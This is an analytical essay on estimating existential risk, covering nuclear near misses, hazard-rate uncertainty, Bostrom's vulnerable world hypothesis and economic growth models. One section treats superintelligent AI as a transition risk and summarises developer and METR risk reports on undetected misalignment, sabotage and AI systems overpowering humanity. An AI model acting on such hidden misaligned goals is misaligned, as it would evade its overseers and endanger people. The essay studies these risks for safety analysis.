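The record is strong evidence against an average risk of 10% a year, and fairly strong evidence against anything much above 4%, but it barely distinguishes between lower rates. Eighty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at 0.01% a year as at 1%, so they should only about double the odds of the lower rate relative to the higher one. Yet the chance of avoiding nuclear war over the next thousand years is 90% at the lower rate and 0.004% at the higher. The record also cannot rule out a hazard that was low for most of the period and is now high.

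A record of survival is also hard to interpret when the hazard is extinction, because only survivors can examine it. Anyone who checks the record after eighty years will find that humanity survived, whether the hazard was 10% a year or 0.001%. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence about such hazards. Others reply that it is evidence of a low hazard, because humanity was far more likely to survive under one. Philosophers often illustrate the dispute with a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, but he could still reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

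The problem is much smaller for nuclear war, because many people would survive to notice it. Suppose a war would have left half as many people alive. If the chance of war were 10% a year, a randomly chosen person alive after eighty years would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of finding that no nuclear war had occurred, compared with 1 in 4,600 if war killed nobody. The correction only doubles the probability, so an annual chance of 10% remains very hard to believe.

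Survivorship bias matters more for Ord's argument that natural risks must be low because humanity has survived 2,000 centuries of them. That record consists entirely of our own survival. Evidence from other species is less affected, because people would be here to count the extinctions however quickly those species died out. Near misses also help, because they leave survivors to record them. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss and suggests looking at when the coin wobbled on its edge, as well as how it landed.

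### An unknown rate is not an average rate

When the evidence doesn't determine the hazard rate, using an average of the plausible values gives badly wrong answers over long periods.

Suppose the hazard of existential catastrophe is either 10% or 0.01% a century, and each is equally likely. The average is 5.005%. At that constant rate, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is

$$(1-0.05005)^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

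But there is no world in this example with a hazard of 5%. Half the probability belongs to a world where the chance of surviving is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, and half to a world where it is $0.9999^{100}$, or about 99%. The correct answer is the average of the two chances of survival:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^{100}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9999^{100}) \approx 49.5\%.$$

The difference comes from whether the hazard is set once or repeatedly. If a coin toss at the start of every century set that century's hazard at either 10% or 0.01%, the 0.6% chance of survival would be right, because 100 centuries would almost certainly include many dangerous ones. If a single toss set the hazard for all time, half of the possible histories would never contain a dangerous century. Hellman's random crises resemble the repeated toss, while doubt about whether his overall rate should be 1% or 0.01% resembles the single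 toss.

The gap widens with time. Over a million years, the chance of survival is about 1 in $10^{223}$ at the constant average rate, but 18% under the mixture. The expected number of further centuries is 19 at the average rate and about 5,000 under the mixture, and nearly all of the 5,000 comes from the safer world.

For people who live through this, the hazard will appear to fall, because each century they survive is evidence that they are in the safer world, as the next table shows.

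| Centuries survived | Probability of being in the 10% world | Apparent hazard for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

Survival gives people evidence about which world they are in, but it doesn't change the hazard in either. People in the 10% world who have lasted ten centuries will be 74% sure that they are in the safer one, and will still face a 10% hazard in the eleventh. Their chance of lasting all 100 centuries was about 1 in 38,000 from the start.

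This kind of uncertainty does not guarantee long-run survival either. Both worlds have a constant hazard above zero, so ruin is eventually certain in each, though the safer one lasts 10,000 centuries on average. Someone who thinks every constant hazard from 0% to 100% a century is equally likely will put the risk in century $n$, if humanity gets that far, at $1/(n+1)$, which falls too slowly to prevent ruin. Humanity has a chance of lasting for ever only if there is some probability that the actual hazard meets the finite-sum condition.

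The example both supports and weakens the case for a permanent institution. An authority that removed 99% of the hazard would raise the chance of surviving 100 centuries from 49.5% to 95%, but almost all of the improvement would be in the dangerous world. In the safer world, the authority would add less than one percentage point and would still have to be paid for.

The authority would also make it harder to find out which world this is. With 99% of the hazard gone, both worlds would usually survive, so ten centuries without a catastrophe would lower the probability of being in the dangerous one only from 50% to 49.75%. Without the authority, the same record would lower it to 26%. To tell whether they still needed the authority, people would have to look for other evidence, such as the attempts it had stopped.

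### Weitzman's result and Shulman's use of it

Economists use the same mathematics to decide how much weight to give to benefits in the distant future. A discount rate shrinks the value of a later benefit by a fixed proportion each year, just as a hazard shrinks the chance of survival. To handle uncertainty about the right rate, the climate economist Martin Weitzman averaged the discount factors, meaning the fractions of value that remain, instead of the rates. Over long periods, high rates contribute almost nothing to this average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest plausible one.

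Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk, applies this to hazards in reply to the argument that high risk now implies a short future. He thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a stable state in which technology and enforceable agreements keep the risk to perhaps around one in a million a century. If so, the chance of never reaching that state cuts the expected length of the future by less than half, and this reduction does not compound each century.

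In the example with two hazards, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is below 1% only if the probability of the 0.01% world is below about 1%. A pessimist would therefore need to be nearly certain that the hazard is high, and believing that it is probably high is not enough. But the result does not show that a safe state is likely, and eighty years of nuclear history cannot show it either. Someone who gives the 0.01% world a probability of one in a thousand will get a survival chance of about one in a thousand.

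The appeal to Weitzman depends on averaging present values. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that an investor could just as well average the sums that people will have at the future date, which gives the opposite result, an effective rate that rises towards the highest plausible one. Suppose the interest rate will be either 1% or 5% for 200 years, with equal probability and continuous compounding. If we average present values, a payment of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $68,000 today, which implies an effective rate of 1.35%. If we average future values, each dollar invested today grows to about $11,000 on average, so about $91 today would match the payment, and the effective rate is 4.65%.

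The disagreement became known as the Gollier–Weitzman puzzle. In a survey of discounting, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, although economists still differ about why and under what conditions.

The puzzle does not affect the 49.5% figure. The chance of surviving is the average of the chances in each possible world, weighted by the probability of that world, and there is no other way to calculate it. Gollier's method would correspond to averaging $e^{ht}$ instead of $e^{-ht}$, and the result would not be the probability of anything. The puzzle does matter for deciding how much to pay now for benefits in the far future, such as when comparing the cost of an institution today with lives saved in a thousand years.

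### Learning from near misses

So far, surviving has only told people about the hazard. It could also lower it, if they change something after a close call.

The Cuban crisis is a documented example. Afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, and the United States fitted locks to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The National Academies also describe a series of accidents in which American aircraft carrying thermonuclear weapons crashed or dropped them. By the late 1960s these accidents had led the United States to stop keeping armed bombers in the air at all times. Designers also made the weapons safer. They had to show that if the explosive in a bomb went off at a single point, the chance of a significant nuclear yield was at most one in a million.

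Disasters can have the same effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tightened security at nuclear facilities, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every member state to make it a crime to help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Nobody has measured how much any of these steps reduced the chance of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism.

The supersonic airliner Concorde is an example of the opposite. It had no fatal accidents before July 2000, but its tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures pierced a fuel tank. That month a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Hellman thinks a proper risk assessment might have grounded the fleet before the crash. People could take each safe landing after a burst tyre as a warning or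 as proof that the aircraft could cope.

He sees the same attitude towards deterrence. In 2008, Hellman wrote that people rejected changes to nuclear policy as too risky, arguing that the existing policy had prevented a world war for 63 years. He could find no study of how risky that policy was. Scouras blames complacency for the poor prospects of funding research into the effects of nuclear war.

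The constant hazard in Hellman's 2008 calculation is partly a guess that learning and forgetting balance. Only the first of his three events led to a crisis, which suggests that governments learned from it, but the fact that the other two happened at all suggests that they did not learn enough. Hellman decided that these considerations roughly cancelled out, so he left the chance that such an event leads to a crisis at one third.

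Even reliable learning may only postpone ruin. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, and each near miss leads people to cut the rate of both by a fifth. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 1% a year, incidents (near misses or catastrophes) come about every nine years at first, and about every 85 years after ten near misses. But each new incident still has a one in eleven chance of being the catastrophe, and another incident always comes. The chance of getting through ten incidents is 39%, and through twenty 15%. Learning still helps a lot, since the tenth incident would arrive after about 300 years on average instead of 90. But it cannot make survival permanent, because near misses become rarer as the world becomes safer, which leaves people fewer chances to learn.

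The result changes if people also make each incident less likely to turn into a catastrophe. If that chance starts at one in eleven and every near miss cuts it by a fifth as well, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 63%. A hotline is meant to do this by giving leaders a way to stop a crisis that has already begun. Locks on nuclear weapons are also meant to make catastrophe less likely once an incident occurs, although the Stanford University handout warns that armed forces would probably remove such safeguards if war seemed imminent.

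## Do new dangerous technologies keep arriving?

Hotlines and weapon locks deal with the dangers of one technology, but do nothing against an engineered virus or whatever people invent after that. If dangerous inventions keep arriving, the total hazard can hold steady or rise even while every older danger shrinks.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot un-invent a technology.

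Bostrom illustrates the luck with nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. In that case, the US government might have closed every physics department, but some of the displaced students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated all the glass they could find, but fragments would still have been everywhere.

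Nuclear bombs are scarce and expensive because their materials are hard to produce, not because of the energy they release. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. Nobody in 1933 could have known that the materials would be hard to produce.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

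- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

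Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. Even an event well past that threshold could leave most people alive, so calculations that assume a final catastrophe do not apply unchanged.

Devastation might also change the hazard that follows. In the darkest version of Bostrom's story, the bombing stops only when society has regressed so far that nobody can assemble a bomb. The danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and generators. Bostrom also mentions a stronger hypothesis, in which some level of technology brings an existential catastrophe by default. Step 2 of the argument for permanent institutions depends on something like this stronger hypothesis, and evidence for the weaker one does not establish it.

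### How the dangers add up

Some inventions are dangerous mainly at first use. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed their result. But such calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

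This kind of danger is a transition risk. If humanity has ten more such transitions to make, each with a 5% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving them all is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

If dangerous inventions never stop arriving, ruin is certain unless the risk per invention falls fast enough that the risks add up to a finite total, the same condition that applied to centuries. At a constant 5% each, the chance of surviving a hundred inventions is 0.6%. Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of economic growth has this pattern. If the risk instead starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth with each invention, the chance of surviving the endless series is 60%, the same as for ten inventions at a constant 5%.

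Other inventions stay dangerous after they arrive, as nuclear arsenals have. Suppose one appears at the start of each decade and adds 0.01% a year to the hazard for good. After 1,000 years the world has a hundred of them, and the hazard has climbed to 1% a year. The first has then been dangerous for a hundred decades, the second for ninety-nine, and so on down to one, so the cumulative risk is

$$H = 0.0001 \times 10 \times (100 + 99 + \cdots + 1) = 5.05,$$

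and the chance of survival is $e^{-5.05}$, about 0.6%. The total grows roughly with the square of time, which makes this pattern much worse in the long run than a constant hazard.

If new dangerous technologies stop arriving after a century, the ten that already exist keep the hazard at 0.1% a year, and the chance of surviving the full 1,000 years is about 38%. Ending the arrivals helps greatly, but the remaining hazard still adds up, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is only about 1 in 21,000.

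### Could there be a last dangerous invention?

New dangerous technologies might eventually stop arriving, because the laws of physics limit what anyone can build and people might one day have invented nearly everything worth inventing. Forecasts of such a ceiling have a poor record, though. Ćirković recalls in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the mathematician John von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. To reach a real ceiling, people would also have to invent almost everything possible, including any technologies that would destroy civilization by default. And Bostrom allows that destruction might keep its advantage over protection even when technology is fully mature, so the danger could continue after new technologies stopped arriving.

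Bostrom thinks that halting all technological development to avoid these dangers would require invention to nearly stop everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours avoiding particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium.

Technology may instead have room to grow but contain few dangers. People have drawn a great many balls without finding a black one, which is some evidence that black balls are rare. If we start by treating every possible share of black balls as equally likely, a thousand safe draws cut the chance that the next ball is black to 1 in 1,002. But the chance of drawing another thousand without a black one is still only about 50%.

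That calculation assumes the draws are random, but they are not. Bostrom suggests connecting the balls with elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others with it, and making the urn long and narrow, so that some balls lie behind others. If the deeper balls differ from the shallow ones, a thousand safe draws near the top are weak evidence about the rest. Nielsen makes a similar point about natural history. If some catastrophic state of matter has not appeared in billions of years, that shows only that chance did not produce it, but a weapon designer who understands the physics can search for it on purpose.

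He gives the example of a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain covered by a thin layer of oxide. Nobody there would have seen a fire. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the sands and burned everything in its path. They could not have inferred this danger from their long record of safety.

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks the urn is a poor model for another reason, because engineers develop technologies in steps that depend on earlier ones. He therefore proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the dangerous ones, the black balls, and not develop them. A good map could show whether many dangers remain, but nobody has yet made one good enough to count them. He concedes that a critic might think the task too complex, and replies that people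 have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

Even a complete map of the dangers would need revising. Nielsen first thought that natural law and the existing level of technology determined which dangers exist, but he came to see that circumstances matter too. For instance, whether a given virus can cause a pandemic depends on which antibodies people's immune systems can already make. An invention that was harmless in one century could therefore be dangerous in another, or vice versa.

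The strongest reason for hope is Bostrom's point that vulnerabilities can close, either because people develop affordable protection or because they lose technological capabilities. The danger from a new vulnerability can also grow gradually, since a new technique may require scarce equipment and expert skill for its first few years, which gives people time to prepare defences. But some vulnerabilities may never close, and Bostrom thinks adequate protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

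The example with one new danger each decade shows how much closure matters. In this table, every danger that closes does so fifty years after it arrives.

| Arrivals | Does each danger close? | Survival, 1,000 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade, without end | No | 0.6% | 0 |
| One a decade, for a century | No | 38% | 0 |
| One a decade, without end | After 50 years | 61% | 0 |
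| One a decade, for a century | After 50 years | 95% | 95% |

If each danger is closed after fifty years, at most five are open at once, and the hazard levels off at 0.05% a year instead of climbing to 1%. Over a thousand years, this reduces the risk more than stopping new dangers from arriving after the first century. Lasting safety requires both measures, unless new dangers become steadily milder or are closed ever faster. Bostrom's remedies, policing and global governance, are meant for vulnerabilities that stay open.

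### Superintelligence as one transition or many

Superintelligent AI could fit any of these patterns, including a single transition. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is vast uncertainty about whether AI systems that improve their own successors will suddenly become able to overpower humanity. If that happens, nearly all the risk could lie in one step. Suppose that step carries a 10% chance of ruin and two thousand other releases carry one in a million each. The chance of surviving everything is then 89.8%, close to the 90% for the transition alone.

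A first superintelligence would end the series of dangerous technologies only if something prevented later ones from being as dangerous. The first system might protect people against its successors, or its developers might share a method that makes the next ones safe. Without some such safeguard, other companies and governments could build equally dangerous systems. If each of ten independent transitions to superintelligence carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%.

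The alternative is that each new model, and each cheaper copy of an old one, brings some new risk. A cheaper copy gives more people access to an existing ability. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026), a September newsletter, listed five new models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released within weeks of each other. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 and matched the stronger Fable 5.1 on most work. By mid-November, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had mentioned five more from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

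At a more modest 20 releases a year, a century brings 2,000. If each carries a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is

$$0.9999^{2000} \approx 82\%.$$

At 60 releases a year, roughly the pace of those two months, the chance of survival is 55%. The risk per release matters even more. With 20 releases a year, the chance of survival is 98% if each release carries a 0.001% risk, but 14% if each carries a 0.1% risk.

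This arithmetic assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the standard way of training models has a hidden flaw that gives every release a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that without the flaw every release is safe. The average risk for the first release is still 0.01%, but the chance of surviving all 2,000 is 99%, because survival depends almost entirely on whether the flaw exists.

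A model may also keep adding risk after its release. If every model permanently added a 0.01% annual risk, the chance of surviving a century at 20 releases a year would be about 1 in 24,000. If developers withdrew each model after a year and that ended its risk, the chance would return to about 82%. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but no one can withdraw a model after thousands of people have copied it.

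### What the risk reports can support

Developers publish assessments of these risks, mostly in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if they do.

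Turning such words into a hazard involves a lot of guesswork, because each can reasonably be read as a range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% and "somewhat likely" means 80%, the risk from this source is at most 0.02%. If they mean 1% and 60%, it could be as high as 0.4%. Over 2,000 independent releases, the chance of survival is 67% at the lower figure and 0.03% at the higher one.

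The ratings also change. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. It also retroactively raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

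*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August rating for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, published in October, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

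If a model is safe because it is not yet very capable, its safety is not evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. The risk per release would then tend to rise, and multiplying today's figure by 2,000 would understate the long-run risk. Anthropic also relies partly on its experience with earlier models to judge that new ones are safe, so an error about one model could carry over to the next.

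Reviewers often look at one model at a time. METR checked Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, and METR (2026) did the same for Mythos 5.1 in September. For the June check, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A judgement like that can help a company decide whether to release a model, but each new model needs a new judgement.

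Releases may be the wrong thing to count. Anthropic's August report includes unreleased models, and the company considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month. That approach measures something closer to a state risk, which builds up while the agents work, whether or not anyone releases them.

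Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. She describes the companies' claims as too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and wants evaluators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, which is often confidential. METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

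## Does growing wealth bring the hazard down?

If dangerous inventions keep arriving, the total hazard will keep falling only if people do more and more to contain them. Some economists expect this to happen, because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this argument furthest. In the 2024 version of their paper, they conclude that faster progress across all technologies usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In the December 2025 version, they look instead for the growth rate that minimises risk, and describe it as typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, faster growth reduces risk as well as making people richer.

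### Technology without policy

The 2024 paper starts with a model that leaves out policy. The hazard depends only on $A$, the overall level of technology, which rises without limit. Each level has its own hazard $\delta(A)$, which reflects everything people can do at that stage, from engineering viruses to making vaccines. Humanity passes through each level once, so the risk from a level is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. If technology advances at speed $\dot A$, the cumulative risk is

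$$\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so roughly halves the risk. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and lasts a century. The chance of catastrophe during that stage is 18%, but it falls to under 10% if progress is twice as fast. Faster progress may make next year more dangerous because the worst levels arrive sooner, but it also shortens the time spent at them.

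If the integral is infinite, ruin is certain, and a temporary burst of faster progress doesn't change that. Permanently faster progress can sometimes make the integral finite. Permanent stagnation makes ruin certain, as with the freeze on technology described earlier.

A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that speeding through the danger makes sense if the hazard's peak is high enough. In this model, the height of the peak doesn't matter to someone who cares only about lasting for ever, but it matters a lot to anyone with a shorter horizon. Suppose people can either stay at a hazard of 0.1% a year or quickly pass through an 86% risk of ruin to reach perfect safety. Crossing is their only chance of lasting for ever, but staying gives them better odds of surviving any period up to about 2,000 years.

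Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out two other limits of this model. It gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer, and its result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures do not, a finite total can become infinite, as in their earlier example.

### A planner who can buy safety

The second model adds a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard is

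$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}.$$

- $A$ is the level of technology, measured by the highest consumption it makes possible. It grows at a constant rate $g$.
- $x$ is the share of that possible consumption that safety policy allows, so actual consumption is $C = Ax$. Banning a risky way of making things lowers $x$, and so does spending on pandemic detection.
- $\bar\delta$ sets the overall scale of the hazard.
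- $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the hazard. If it is 1, doubling $A$ doubles the hazard.
- $\beta$ measures how strongly sacrifice lowers the hazard. If it is 2, halving $x$ cuts the hazard to a quarter.

New technology always adds danger in this model, because $\alpha$ is positive. The hopeful assumption is that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Replacing $x$ with $C/A$ gives $\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha-\beta}C^{\beta}$, which falls as technology advances if consumption stays the same. People could therefore devote all of their growth to safety and become steadily safer without becoming poorer. If $\beta$ were no larger than $\alpha$, they could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

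How much the planner gives up depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often measure this with a number $\gamma$, using the utility function

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of $C$, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If $\gamma$ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility has a ceiling. With $\gamma = 2$, utility is $1 - 1/C$, which stays below 1 however large consumption grows.

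The planner tightens policy until the last bit of consumption given up costs as much as the safety it buys. Writing $v$ for the value of civilisation's future, this condition is

$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}.$$

When $\gamma$ is above 1, growth lowers the fraction in two ways. A richer society loses less utility by giving up a given share of its consumption, so the numerator falls. It also has a more valuable future to protect, so the denominator rises.

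In a poor society, giving up consumption for safety isn't worthwhile, so the planner leaves $x$ at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Past some level of wealth, the planner starts to restrict consumption and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economists' idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The curve offers an economic reason to believe in a time of perils, in which people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to give up much consumption to avoid it.

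The planner does not need to care much about the distant future, because in this model a proportional increase in wealth affects policy about as much as an equal proportional cut in the discount rate. The prospect of faster growth also makes policy stricter straight away, because it raises $v$ before anyone becomes richer.

### When the hazard falls fast enough

Humanity can survive in the long run only if the hazard falls fast enough that its total over all time is finite, and whether it does depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is above 1, $v$ approaches a ceiling, the hazard eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and the total is finite. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow for the total to be finite. If $\gamma$ is below 1, consumption stays so attractive that the planner lets the hazard settle at a constant level above zero.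 Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting forever only if $\gamma$ is above 1. Many economists' estimates lie in that range, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central value.

Their simulation sets growth in technology and the discount rate at 2% a year, $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 2. They scale today's hazard to about 0.1% a year, a figure used by the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard peaks at nearly 0.18% a year about 25 years from now, and the chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would add 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

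These settings are illustrative, not forecasts, but they show how slowly growing wealth lowers the hazard, even with an ideal planner. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, which halves it every 173 years. Roughly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

Growth also has to stay fast. If technology grew only as a power of time, $t^k$, then under the simulation's settings a society would have a chance of surviving only if $k$ were above 5. With $k = 4$, it would keep getting richer and tightening its policy for ever, but would still be certain to destroy itself.

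### Danger from the act of inventing

The danger discussed so far comes from having a technology. Danger could also come from developing one, which is called a transition risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls growth of this kind "Russian roulette" because nearly all new ideas raise consumption, but a few could kill enormous numbers of people.

In the simplest model in *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2010), each generation chooses a growth rate $g$ and survives with probability $e^{-\delta g}$, so faster growth is more dangerous. The best choice satisfies

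$$1+g = \frac{\eta}{\delta},$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage by which utility rises when consumption rises by 1%. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, $\eta$ eventually settles at 0.5 however rich people become. With $\delta$ at 0.1, each generation then multiplies its consumption by five and accepts a 33% chance of death. If that is a chance of everyone dying together, ruin is certain.

If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, $\eta$ shrinks as people get richer, and they choose less and less growth until they stop growing. Jones gives the example of someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, and would value an extra day of life more than sushi for breakfast. A society that stops growing in time survives forever, because existing technologies pose no danger in this model. When Jones adds research into life-saving technology, concern for safety can slow growth, for example from 4% a year to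 1%, but never stops it.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same reasoning to an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In his model, it is worth running the AI until that ratio reaches ten. With $\gamma$ at 1, this takes 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With $\gamma$ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, they should not start with either value of $\gamma$. Jones says he made up the risk figures, but the example shows how strongly the decision depends on $\gamma$. An AI that also lengthened lives could justify much larger risks, because longer life loses value more slowly than extra consumption.

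Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by multiplying the hazard by $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where $\zeta$ measures how much more dangerous each year becomes when progress speeds up. Without policy, speed doesn't change the total risk if $\zeta$ is 1, as in Jones's models, because each invention carries the same risk whenever it comes. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

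When both kinds of risk are present, the best speed lies in between. Suppose that as technology advances through a given range at today's speed, existing dangers add 0.1 to the total hazard and new experiments add 0.025, with $\zeta = 2$.

| Speed | From existing dangers | From experiments | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 |
| Today's | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Double | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
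| Quadruple | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

Doubling the speed is safest in this example. If experiments instead added 0.4 at today's speed, halving that speed would be safest. The 2025 version states the general result that the safest growth rate can be finite but is always above zero if existing technology carries any risk (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, an article on a business site). This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but does not show that today's speed is too low.

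Allowing for policy makes faster progress look safer. In the 2024 model, once the planner has begun restricting consumption, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as $\zeta$ is below $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 at the simulation's settings. This result depends largely on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses does this, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that in other plausible models faster progress would not reduce transition risk.

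### What happens if the rules lapse

In the model with policy, the hazard falls only because the planner keeps lowering $x$. With $x$ held fixed, the hazard would rise forever as the economy grows. The next table shows what the simulation's settings imply for the policy, and for a year in which all controls suddenly ended.

| Years from now | Share of possible consumption allowed | Yearly hazard under the policy | Chance of catastrophe in one year without it |
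|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 25 | 100% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 125 | 29% | 0.11% | 1.3% |
| 225 | 8% | 0.07% | 9% |
| 325 | 2.5% | 0.04% | 51% |

After 325 years, technology could support 665 times today's consumption, but people would consume only about 17 times as much as today. They would be safer than people are now but would depend far more on the controls. Ending the controls would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe within a year. If the controls stayed in place but stopped tightening, the hazard would double every 35 years and the chance of surviving another two centuries would be about 30%, compared with 94% if they kept tightening.

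The model therefore supports lasting regulation, and gives no reason to think people will ever be rich enough to do without it. 2PM concludes instead from the paper that people should express caution "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". But $x$ includes outright bans, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, one of the main ways growth lowers risk is by bringing severe regulation sooner.

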